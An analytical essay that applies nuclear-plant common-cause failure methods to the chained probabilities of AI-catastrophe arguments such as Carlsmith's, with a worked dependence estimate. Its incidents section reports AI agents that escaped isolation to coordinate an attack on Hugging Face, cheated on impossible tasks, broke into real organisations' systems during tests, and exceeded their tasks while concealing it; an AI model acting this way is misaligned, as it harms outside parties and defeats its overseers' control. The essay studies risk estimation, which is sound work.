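For digital equipment, the first step is to decide whether the problem needs a common-cause parameter. When one controller operates several pumps and valves, Ma and colleagues advise modeling it explicitly, as analysts would a shared electrical bus. The model then needs a failure probability for the controller but no beta factor.

Redundant channels that run the same software need a beta factor or alpha factor, but records of such channels failing together are scarce. The NRC asked INL in 2024 to find out whether operating experience could support estimates for digital systems, but Ma and colleagues had no results to report two years later.

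Shorthill and colleagues adapt the hardware checklist to fill this gap. Their version assesses the similarity of the channels' inputs instead of physical separation, because identical programs in separate rooms will still fail together if they receive the same data. They also give more weight to diversity and raise the maximum beta factor from 0.3 to 0.999. Their example is a reactor trip system with eight identical processors, two in each of four divisions, that compare sensor readings with safety limits. For a failure of all eight, the hardware checklist gives a beta factor of 0.045 and the software checklist gives 0.429.

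Each processor also belongs to a smaller group with its partner in the same division, which receives the same sensor data. The software beta factor for that group is 0.568. Adding the beta factors for the two groups leaves only 0.3% of software failures confined to one processor. Shorthill and colleagues say that the dominance of shared failures matches their assumptions about software without diversity. This match does not independently support the scores, because they had changed the scale to allow such a result.

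In the same example, the method gives an implausible result for a second set of processors, which vote on the trip signals. These processors all run the same software on the same inputs, so they should be at least as likely to fail together as the first set, whose inputs differ between divisions. But in the model, 43% of their software failures affect only one processor, compared with 0.3% in the first set. The difference arises because the voting processors belong to only one group and get one beta factor, while each processor in the first set gets two.

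In licensing, the NRC has largely avoided needing a probability of this kind. Under its 1993 policy, applicants must assume that a shared fault has disabled a digital safety system, and analyse each accident in the plant's safety report on that basis. If the fault could disable a safety function, the applicant must provide a diverse means of protection that is unlikely to fail from the same cause. In 2023 the commissioners widened the policy to let applicants use risk analysis instead to show that a design is adequate.

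If a plant can withstand the assumed failure, the size of the beta factor does not affect the conclusion. If the plant needs a diverse backup, the analyst has to judge whether the backup could share the fault. Two teams can write different programs for different hardware and still make the same error if both work from the same mistaken specification.

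## Which steps carry over to the premises of an AI risk argument

Digital control equipment has few recorded joint failures, but an analyst can compare it with machines that have failed. There is no failure record of any kind for catastrophes caused by advanced AI. People who estimate the probability of such a catastrophe often use a premise chain, in which they assign a probability to each of several premises that must all be true for the conclusion to hold. This resembles a fault-tree gate that needs several failures together. For the two emergency pumps, multiplying the probabilities as if the failures were independent gave an answer about 20 times too low. Treating the premises as independent can cause the same kind of error.

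### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out six premises about APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems in the period up to 2070. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It plans in pursuit of objectives and has a reasonably accurate picture of what it would gain from power over people. In the table, "misaligned" describes a system that would seek power in unintended ways because of problems with its objectives.

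| Premise, assuming all those above it | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
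| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for cases that break one of the premises, such as someone building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. The figure ranges from about 1% to about 40% depending on whether the premises get low or high values, and Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with mood and whichever considerations were salient at the time.

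In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the estimate to more than 10%, without giving new values for the individual premises. Small changes to those values would be enough, since raising each of the first five probabilities by about a seventh (from 65% to 74%, for example, or from 40% to 46%) nearly doubles the product. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. That statement has no 2070 deadline and doesn't mention the six premises, so it isn't a third estimate of the same probability.

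### When multiplication is exact

Multiplying the six numbers does not assume that the premises are independent. For any events A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

where the bar means "given". The rule holds exactly however strongly the events depend on each other, and it extends to any number of premises.

The staggered calculation for the pumps had the same form, with 0.0205 as the chance that pump B has failed given that A has. Every probability in Carlsmith's chain after the first is already conditional, so the calculation allows for dependence. Multiplying the product by a further allowance for shared causes would count them twice.

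The conditions on premises are easily lost when an argument is restated. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the six premises as unconditional claims and says so in a footnote. This does no harm in that paper, because Thorstad wants to challenge the reasoning behind particular premises. But a reader who assigned probabilities to the restated premises could not multiply them to get the probability that all six are true.

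Judging the conditional probabilities is the hard part. For premise 5, the reader has to imagine a world where APS systems exist, many people want them, aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones, and misaligned ones have already done more damage than six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith's 40% is meant as a judgement about that world, which may differ from ours in ways not stated in the premises.

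### Whether long chains give answers that are too low

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky argues that people who estimate a probability by multiplying through a list of stages tend to get a number that is far too low. His main example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets implied 74%.

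Yudkowsky blames three habits. Forecasters don't properly condition on the earlier stages, partly because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through one. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so every stage they add lowers the product. If six premises each deserve 95%, their product is 74%, but a cautious forecaster who assigns 80% to each gets 26%.

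The Trump forecast mainly illustrates poor conditioning. A candidate who has won the early contests is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, and that strength helps in every later contest. Correcting only the last two stages would have raised the original forecast from 1.6% to 4.6%. But this is a single case, and Yudkowsky picked it when most of the result was known, so it can't show how often the error happens.

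Yudkowsky most harshly criticizes Jeff Kaufman's breakdown of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people for later revival, will work. Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) describes the list of habits as a way to get a predictive model wrong, a milder charge than "fallacy" suggests. Readers who replied to Yudkowsky asked whether the fallacy was using such breakdowns at all or the mistakes people make with them. One relayed a participant's recollection that the top forecasters in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, used them all the time.

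Another reader defended part of the criticism. Kaufman's numbers gave about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, a likely explanation is that cryonics had become large and successful, which would also make revival more likely. To condition properly, Kaufman would have had to account for explanations like this across about 30 separate probabilities.

Carlsmith names much the same risks and, as a check, tries a shorter chain with three premises: APS systems become possible (65%), aligned ones are much harder to build (35%), and misaligned ones disempower humanity catastrophically (20%). The product is 4.6%. The shorter chain drops the requirement of strong incentives, so its product should be at least as high as that of the six-premise version, but it is slightly lower. Although the gap is trivial, the agreement near 5% is a weak check because Carlsmith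 tried to keep the versions consistent and admits to being used to thinking in six premises by then. Carlsmith also points out that a short chain can make it harder to see how many things have to happen.

A better test is to have someone who disagrees assign probabilities to the short chain. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares gives the same three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, for a product of 77%. The two products differ by a factor of 17, and the number of premises can't explain any of that gap because it is the same in both. Most of the gap comes from the last premise, which Soares puts at 95% and the other estimate puts at 20%. Part of it may come from definitions, since Soares works with a broader idea of dangerous AI than APS systems. Soares also suspects that 77% is too low, partly for the reasons Yudkowsky gives.

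A long chain of claims does not have to produce a small probability. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* evaluates eleven claims and reaches 42% before any adjustment for other people's views. (P(doom) is common shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) If the 42% is a plain product, the claims average about 92% each.

Some critics object more to the argument's direction than to its length. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland thinks the breakdown biases readers towards low estimates because it asks how a catastrophe would come about. Lifland would ask instead what it takes to make one extremely unlikely. If safety needs several things to go right, catastrophe belongs under an OR gate, and each extra requirement adds to the risk.

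That framing can also bias an estimate. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that listing alternative routes can inflate the total. If ten independent routes should each get 1%, the total is about 10%, but a forecaster who is reluctant to go below 5% for any route gets 40%. Wording matters too, even when the arithmetic doesn't change. A comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which the commenter found far too confident.

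So the case that chains are biased downward consists of a plausible mechanism and a few examples. Poor conditioning is the most serious part of that case, because a forecaster can make that mistake whether there are three premises or thirty. It is also the part that plant analysts have methods for.

### Definitions before numbers

Before counting failures, a plant analyst decides where a pump's boundary lies and what flow counts as a failure. Carlsmith does the same for premise 4 by setting a damage threshold of $1 trillion in 2021 dollars. "Strong incentives" in premise 2 has no threshold. Carlsmith concedes that the premises are too imprecise for a prediction market.

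A loosely defined term does the most harm when its meaning shifts between premises. Thorstad notes that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned on common definitions. A reader using that sense would rate premise 3 as nearly certain and premise 4 as very unlikely. A reader who counts only dangerous power-seeking as misalignment would do roughly the reverse. The two might agree on the product but disagree about both premises, or one reader might switch senses halfway and get a product that doesn't match either definition. The same problem arises when one analyst counts a hot bearing as a failure and another takes the failure probability from a plant that doesn't.

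### Causes that reach several premises

Coupling factors have a close equivalent. The table lists three influences that Carlsmith discusses, with the premises each one bears on.

| Shared influence | Premises | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Competition between developers | 3, 4, 5 | Makes risky systems more attractive to deploy, and puts cautious developers at a disadvantage when they try to contain them |
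| Fast capability growth | 1, 4, 5 | Brings APS systems sooner and leaves less time to learn from early failures |
| Early, visible accidents | 4, 5 | Lower both, if people respond with recalls, regulation or bans |

The last row has no counterpart among the pumps. In common-cause models for plant equipment, a shared cause can only make joint failure more likely, but the truth of one premise can make another less likely. Carlsmith notes that accidents at nuclear plants led countries such as the United States to build fewer of them, and a frightening AI failure might lead to equally drastic restrictions. An analyst therefore can't assume that accounting for dependence will raise the product of the premises' probabilities.

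Premises can also share an argument. Thorstad points out that the leading defences of premises 3 and 4 both appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that many kinds of agent would seek power because it helps with so many different goals. Premises 5 and 6 need a stronger version, in which agents would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. Thorstad finds the leading arguments for that version inadequate. By analogy, money helps with most people's goals, but few would rob a bank to get it, because they also care about other things.

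Anyone persuaded by this argument should become more doubtful about several premises, but shouldn't apply the full discount to each. Premise 4 assumes that premise 3 is true, and premise 5 assumes that misaligned systems have already sought power on a huge scale. If those assumptions hold, much of the doubt about whether AI systems seek power is gone, so the discount belongs mainly on the first premise it affects. Repeating it at every step is the conditioning error that Yudkowsky describes, even if the argument for the discount is reasonable.

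The six numbers also share a source, Carlsmith, who says that the people he talks to most about these issues are heavily selected for being worried about them. The nearest comparison is a single crew servicing every pump. Asking other people for their numbers helps only if they didn't learn their views from the same circle.

### Named causes and a remainder

Plant analysts explicitly model known dependences, such as a shared electrical bus or a digital controller, and use the common-cause parameter only for the rest. The same division works for premises, and it reduces the amount of imagining forecasters have to do, which they do badly.

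Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance of severe competition between developers. Premises 3, 4 and 5 each have an 80% chance of being true if it occurs and a 20% chance if it doesn't, and are otherwise independent. Each premise then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%.

But if premise 3 is true, the chance of severe competition rises from 50% to 80%, which raises the probability of premise 4 to 68%. If premises 3 and 4 are both true, the chance of severe competition is 94%, and the probability of premise 5 rises to 76%. The probability that all three premises are true is 0.5 × 0.68 × 0.76, or 26%, about twice the naive figure. The forecaster only had to judge each premise with and without severe competition, because the updates follow from Bayes' rule.

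The clause "with no other connection" sets aside any remaining links between the premises. An analyst who suspects such links might raise the last figure from 76% to 80%, which would bring the product to 27%, and record that the extra four points are a judgement about unnamed causes. Keeping this adjustment separate lets a critic accept the part about competition and reject the rest. It also helps prevent counting the same cause twice. Carlsmith's 65% for premise 4 already includes the effect of pressure on developers to keep up with less responsible rivals, so an analyst should not raise it again for that reason.

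Screening also carries over, as a way to decide which premises deserve this much work. With Carlsmith's numbers, setting premise 6 to 100% raises the total only from 5.1% to 5.4%, while setting either premise 3 or premise 5 to 100% raises it to 12.8%.

### A date and a basis for every value

Revisions to a chain of premises can be as hard to interpret as the drop in INL's generic prior between 2005 and 2007. Carlsmith raised his risk estimate from 5% to more than 10% over about a year, and readers can't tell from his note whether he changed his technology forecast, his view of alignment, or all six probabilities slightly.

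*My P(doom) is 17.42%* is more informative on this point. Its final estimate is higher than the previous one, but it attributes only a modest part of the rise to new evidence. Most of the rise came from dropping an earlier adjustment method, which had cut the risk more than tenfold and which the author now calls completely wrong. A reader who saw only the two totals might have attributed the increase to new evidence about AI.

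A useful record would state, for each premise, the value, the date, the definition used, the supporting evidence and which other premises it assumes. The date matters most for premise 1, because its 65% was an April 2021 forecast about technology and would be more than five years old if reused in late 2026.

### Why pairs of premises are not enough

Even a complete set of estimates of the dependence between pairs of premises can leave the probability that all the premises hold undetermined. Pairwise estimates are appealing because people find it easier to think about two premises at a time.

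Take three premises, A, B and C, each with a probability of 0.5. Suppose every pair is independent, so that learning whether one is true reveals nothing about either of the others. Let A and B be the results of two fair coin tosses, each true if its coin lands heads. Now define C in one of two ways:

- C is true when exactly one of A and B is true. All three can then never be true together, so the joint probability is 0.
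- C is true when A and B are both true or both false. Whenever A and B are true, C is true as well, so the joint probability is 0.25.

In both cases C has a probability of 0.5 and is independent of A and of B. If all three premises were fully independent, their joint probability would be 0.125. The same answers about single premises and pairs are therefore compatible with a joint probability of 0, 0.125 or 0.25, and mixing the two definitions can give any value between 0 and 0.25.

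The two definitions differ in P(C | A and B), which is 0 under one and 1 under the other. A chain of conditional probabilities requires that number, and you can't get it by asking about two premises at a time. Similarly, a trillion-dollar accident might not halt AI development on its own, and neither might broad agreement among experts about the danger, but the two together could.

A full description of how six premises can be true or false in combination takes 63 independent numbers. The six single probabilities and the 15 pairwise probabilities provide 21 of them. Plant analysts have the same problem when they use records from pairs of pumps to estimate failures in a group of four, and they make up for the missing data with an assumed ρ. For premises, it is better to keep the order of the chain and estimate the probability of each premise given that all the earlier ones are true. This takes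 only six numbers, though the last few are hard to judge.

### Steps that need a failure record

Premise 5 has no equivalent of an alpha factor's denominator. An analyst could try to build one from other technologies by counting how often people contained a danger after it had done serious harm. Carlsmith mentions cases on both sides: restraint over human cloning and nuclear power, and decades of inadequate action on climate change. But the fraction would depend largely on who chose the cases. The analyst would also have to exclude many of them, as INL had to exclude reactors with a single turbine-driven pump from its count. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but as Carlsmith puts it, it isn't trying to spread. A technology that can't pursue goals offers little evidence about how often people would fail to contain power-seeking.

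The lack of a denominator leads to the broader objection that an alpha factor is a frequency, while the probability of a premise is only a degree of belief. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity, and calls the figures insiders quote best guesses. The best reply is that the multiplication rule applies to degrees of belief too. Someone who gives A 50%, B given A 50%, and both together 40% has made a mistake, whatever the evidence, and would accept a set of bets certain to lose money. Alpha factors also contain degrees of belief, since a coder who scores a degraded pump 0.5 is giving an opinion about an emergency that never happened. But this reply defends only the use of the arithmetic. Hundreds of events constrain an alpha factor for common equipment, and nothing comparable constrains the 40%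 for premise 5.

The plant formulas also treat components as interchangeable, but premises differ in kind, so an average over "any two premises" would be meaningless. Premise 1 is a forecast about engineering, while premise 6 depends partly on what makes a future valuable. Thorstad lists philosophical grounds for denying premise 6, such as the view that creating additional happy people doesn't make the world better.

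Unlike the number of pumps in a plant, the number of premises in an argument depends on how the writer divides it. Carlsmith could present the same argument with six premises or three, and any rule that derived dependence from the size of the group would give different answers for the two versions.

Plant analysts can also estimate how much plants differ from one another, because they have about a hundred reactors to compare. An AI risk argument concerns a single case, whether AI disempowers humanity, so there is no variation between cases to estimate. If ten forecasters give ten values for premise 5, the spread shows only how much their opinions about that case differ, and they could all be wrong in the same direction.

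Finally, a plant analyst can start from a poor prior and let the record correct it, as happened with the diesel generators. Observation will help more with some premises of the AI argument than with others. It can settle the first two, and Carlsmith chose 2070 partly so that many readers would live to see how the claims turned out. Smaller incidents may provide evidence on premises 3 and 4 before then. Direct confirmation of premise 5 would come too late to help anyone, and people could still dispute premise 6 after the event.

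## A worked dependence estimate for two AI risk premises

There is no failure record from which to estimate how strongly one premise of an AI risk argument depends on another, so an analyst needs other evidence. Forecasters have estimated how much one event would change their forecast of another, researchers have counted the errors that language models make together, and AI developers published detailed incident reports in 2026. None of these measures how often premise B is true when premise A is.

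### Conditional forecasts

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed three superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of accurate forecasts) and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. They turned the warning signs the interviewees named into 75 precise questions. For a selection of these questions, eight superforecasters and eleven experts then estimated how likely the event in each question was, and how likely AI would be to cause human extinction by 2100 if it happened.

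The result is a relative risk, the probability of extinction given the event divided by the overall probability of extinction. The same ratio gives the error from assuming independence. If it is 3, multiplying the two separate probabilities gives a third of the true probability of both events. For the two emergency pumps, the ratio was about 20.

One question was whether, by 2030, AI systems would be preventing many people from voting, moving freely or accessing their money. The average relative risk was 1.9 among experts and 13.4 among superforecasters. But one superforecaster, whose estimate of extinction would rise from 0.1% to 10% if this happened, accounts for nearly all of the superforecasters' average. The other seven had an average ratio of about 1.

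The superforecasters' average ratio also breaks a rule that the survey software checked for each person. Their average probability for this question was 16%, and an event with that probability can raise the probability of anything else by a factor of at most 1/0.16, or 6.25. The average ratio is higher than that, so no coherent forecaster could hold both averages, and an analyst shouldn't combine them in one calculation. McCaslin and colleagues warn readers not to put too much weight on ratings from so few people.

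The two groups sometimes disagreed even about whether a condition would raise or lower the risk. If no aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed by 2070, the experts' estimate of extinction risk would rise by half, while the superforecasters' would fall by a fifth. The superforecasters may have taken the lack of an aligned AGI as a sign that there would be no AGI at all.

Estimates for pairs of premises don't determine the joint distribution of all of them, so a follow-up survey asked seven superforecasters for the probabilities of all 16 combinations of four events. The group's estimate of extinction risk would be 10.7 times its current level if all four events happened, and about 0.3 times that level if none did. Two of the seven had roughly quadrupled their overall estimates since the main survey, perhaps because of recent news or because they had now worked through the combinations.

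The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert estimated a 2% chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid.

The fivefold gap compares two conditional figures, so it is not a relative risk. If these were the only two scenarios and rapid progress had a 25% chance, the overall risk would be 4%, and the relative risk of rapid progress would be 2.5. The gap also depends on the deadline. For a catastrophe by 2030, the medians are 0.08% and 1%, a more than twelvefold gap.

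All these figures describe dependence in people's beliefs. McCaslin and colleagues found their interviewees through their funders and their own networks, so some of the experts may have learnt from one another which events go together.

### Errors that language models share

Some records of dependence between AI systems have a proper denominator. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices would match 33% of the time. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

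Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2% (95% range 3.0% to 8.1%). A statistical model fitted to the models' pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%. Chen also proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all the models fail together, the same difficulty that arose with three premises.

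Buying models from different companies is therefore a weak defence. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better measure of difference. They used a compression program to estimate how much structure two models' answers shared. Among 38 models, the pairs that shared the least structure had about half as much chance-corrected shared failure as the pairs that shared the most.

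*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the beta factor to three AI agents whose answers go to a majority vote. It treats part of the strongest agent's failure probability as shared by all three. Agents built on different models often still use the same prompt template and source of evidence. The voting rule must be treated separately, like the electrical bus that supplied both pumps, because adding agents cannot make up for a faulty rule.

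These studies bear on a premise only if its truth depends on several AI systems failing together. One example is the premise that safeguards will fail, if the safeguards are AI models checking each other's work. Even then, the shared errors are mainly evidence about how probable that premise is, and provide little evidence about whether it becomes more probable when another premise is true.

### The incidents of 2026

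Incident reports are the closest equivalent to a plant's operating events. In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skills. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

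Several coupling factors are apparent. The agents exchanged messages through a shared software repository. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they held the same false belief about how the test was scored. One lesson OpenAI drew is that security controls need to be independent of one another.

The attack is much harder to turn into a count. It could be 700 failures among 1,200 agents, 700 among tens of thousands, or one common-cause event. Idaho National Laboratory's rules for plant equipment would favour the last. The data would then consist of one event, with no record of how many comparable experiments ran without trouble.

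The denominator is just as unstable in Anthropic's reports. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic had searched 141,006 test runs, which gives a rate of about 2 incidents per 100,000. In September, it reported a fourth incident and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which gives less than 1 per 100 million. The rate fell about 2,500-fold, presumably because most of the added transcripts gave the model little opportunity to attack anyone.

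All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a configuration error had left the internet connection open. They are therefore closer to one event than to four for a study of dependence.

The stated cause changed too. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models showed two forms of misalignment, recklessness and interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on. An analyst who coded the cause in July would have had to recode it within weeks.

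AI developers can rerun an event, which plant engineers rarely can. In a simulated version of one test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The number of trials behind these rates is known, although Anthropic is unsure how well the rates apply outside a simulation. Another model had stopped its attack when it realised the target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the transcript, so the good outcome may have been luck. For much the same reason, the NRC gives no credit for a second pump that passes its test.

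METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them (57%), the agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal something. We can't use this percentage to estimate how often agents that overstep also deceive, because of how the cases were selected. METR picked 18 of them as the most interesting from a quick review of its own tests, in which it had found more than 100 cheating solutions. Another 21 come from Anthropic's published reports on its models and only 3 from OpenAI's, a difference that may only reflect which company publishes more.

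Companies also decide which incidents to disclose. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes agents that reportedly made over 15,000 edits to a German wiki. OpenAI had not disclosed this incident because it resembled ones already made public. Omitting repeats may be sensible in a public announcement, but it makes counts based on those announcements unreliable, because the analyst needs to include the repeats.

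According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, OpenAI has since acknowledged that the industry lacks standards for when and how to report such events. Fortune (2026) reports that the company promised a framework in September, and that some safety researchers doubted a voluntary one would be enough.

Better reports would make the coding easier. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) identifies activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools as information investigators need. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations to establish which safeguards were active and whether the behaviour can be traced to particular training runs. With that information, a coder could assign a cause and a coupling factor. Estimating frequency would still require the number of similar runs in which nothing went wrong.

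### An invented example

The probabilities and weights in this example are invented to show the arithmetic, although the incidents are real. Take two premises:

- A: by 2040, a widely used AI system seeks power in ways its developer did not intend.
- B: the leading developers' safeguards in 2040 are too weak to stop such a system.

Each premise has a probability of 0.4. If they are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. Given only these two probabilities, it could be anywhere from 0, if the premises are never true together, to 0.4, if they are always true together.

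The missing number is P(B given A). The analyst gives it a beta prior with a = 0.8 and b = 1.2. The prior's mean is 0.4, so the calculation starts from independence, and the prior carries as much weight as two observed cases.

The analyst then looks for cases in which AI agents did something like A and checks whether the safeguards failed. Each case gets a relevance weight, here 0.2, as an event from another plant would in an impact vector.

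| Case | Reason for the coding | For B | Against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Agents got past measures meant to isolate them | 0.2 | 0 |
| Anthropic's four incidents, counted once | The company found them only in a later search | 0.2 | 0 |
| Edits to the German wiki | Agents made thousands of edits on an outside website | 0.2 | 0 |
| METR's 44 cases, counted once | Routine monitoring could have caught all of them | 0 | 0.2 |
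| Total | | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Adding the totals to the prior gives a = 1.4 and b = 1.4. The mean of P(B given A) rises to 0.5, so the probability that both premises are true rises to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20.

A colleague might choose a prior with the same mean but five times the weight, a = 4 and b = 6. The same cases then give an estimate of 4.6 / 10.8, or 0.43, and a joint probability of 0.17. The cases have a total weight of only 0.8, less than one direct observation, so the prior supplies 71% of the total weight in the first estimate and 93% in the second.

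The incidents give no reason to prefer one prior over the other. INL could at least base the mean of its generic prior on about 3,000 failure events, but in this example the analyst chose the weight of two cases.

### Which judgements matter

The next table changes one judgement at a time.

| Change | P(B given A) | Both true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Prior with five times the weight | 0.43 | 0.17 |
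| Prior mean of 0.6 instead of 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| All relevance weights halved | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| All relevance weights doubled | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Anthropic's incidents coded against B | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Unreported successes add 1.8 against B | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| P(A) of 0.5 instead of 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The row for unreported successes is the most worrying because it reverses the conclusion. When a safeguard stops an agent, often nothing gets reported, so the published cases probably include too few that count against B. If the missing cases would add 1.8 to the total, the joint probability falls below 0.16, its value under independence. Plant data have the same problem when they include every joint failure but only some of the single failures.

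The four cases may also share the same doubt about relevance. The weight of 0.2 could mean a 20% chance that incidents from 2026 are a good guide to the systems of 2040, and an 80% chance that they are no guide. Then either all four cases count fully or none of them counts. The mean of P(B given A) is 0.63 if they count and stays at 0.40 if they don't. Weighting these means by 20% and 80% gives 0.45, and a joint probability of 0.18 instead of 0.20.

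The analyst also has to decide whether the incidents are evidence of dependence. If P(B) stays at 0.4 while P(B given A) rises to 0.5, then the probability of B when A is false has to fall to 1/3. Someone who thinks the incidents reveal weak safeguards whether or not A is true should raise P(B) to 0.5 too. The joint probability is still 0.20, but the premises are independent again.

The analyst has to write down each of these choices to do the calculation, so a critic can see which one to dispute, but the calculation doesn't justify any of them.

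### Reporting the result

A report of this estimate should begin with its range. The 90% range for P(B given A) is 0.09 to 0.91, which puts the joint probability between 0.04 and 0.36 even if P(A) is exactly 0.4. Before the analyst added the cases, the range for the joint probability was 0.01 to 0.36, so the cases moved the mean but barely narrowed the range. With the heavier prior, the updated range is 0.08 to 0.27, mainly because the analyst claimed to know more at the start.

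The sensitivity table should appear next to the range and include the reason for each value. Readers who reject one judgement can then find the estimate that follows from their own judgement.

Two people should code the cases independently, using the same written definitions. A second coder could reasonably object to the treatment of Anthropic's incidents, because the company had run the models without the safeguards that protect its released products and later found that its new live monitors reliably caught the same behaviour. Coding this case against B lowers the joint probability to 0.17. The report should give both results and explain the disagreement, instead of printing a single agreed coding as INL does.

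A second AI model is a poor substitute for a second person. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If errors in coding incidents are similarly correlated, averaging two models' answers would cut the error variance by about 12%, compared with about 40% for two people's. METR used Claude Opus 4.7 to score the severity of its 44 incidents, seven of which came from Anthropic's report on that model. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges tend to overrate weaker models, especially those from their own company. They tested judgments of accuracy, not severity, but their finding is a good reason to have people check a sample of the scores.

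The report should also state in advance what would change the estimate. For example, an incident that resembles premise A closely enough to get a weight of 1 would raise the joint probability from 0.20 to 0.25 if the safeguards failed, and lower it to 0.15 if they held. Agreeing on this beforehand makes it harder to adjust the weight once the outcome is known.

The forecasting questions in *Conditional Trees* are a useful model for defining such an observation. One asks whether, by 2050, developers will have to try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system because it has taken control of financial accounts, infiltrated key systems or sought power in some other listed way. In Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), the public can forecast extinction risk conditional on four indicators from the study, so analysts can compare the original eight superforecasters with a larger group.

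### Is the number spuriously precise?

The estimate of 0.20 rests on an arbitrary prior and less than one observation, so its second decimal place is doubtful, and quoting it without its inputs makes it look like a measurement. This is a weaker reason to avoid the calculation altogether, because multiplying 0.4 by 0.4 also requires a value for P(B given A). Multiplying fixes that value at 0.4 regardless of the evidence, which is a stronger assumption than either of the priors.

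Giving a range of 0.04 to 0.36 instead of the mean doesn't remove the problem, because the ends of the range depend on the same prior and weights. Only the range from 0 to 0.4 needs no judgement about dependence, and it is too wide for most purposes. Still, a wide range is sometimes enough. If a precaution is worth taking even when the joint probability is 0.04, the decision doesn't depend on whether the true figure is 0.17 or 0.20.

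Scenarios are more useful when the analyst can name the shared cause, such as the competition between developers considered earlier. Suppose severe competition has a probability of 0.2, and A and B each have a probability of 0.8 with it and 0.3 without it, but are otherwise independent. Each premise then has an overall probability of 0.4, and their joint probability is 0.20, the same as in the example. But the analyst can also report that the joint probability is 0.64 with severe competition and 0.09 without it.

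Those two numbers are as invented as the others, but they are more useful to readers. Someone who thinks severe competition is certain can use 0.64 directly, and anyone can watch for signs of such competition. The Forecasting Research Institute reports its panel's estimates this way, with separate figures for slow and rapid progress. An analyst who can name the main shared cause should present the scenarios first and put the beta calculation in an appendix. If no cause stands out, the example supports no more precision than "about one in five, but possibly anywhere from 4% to 36%".
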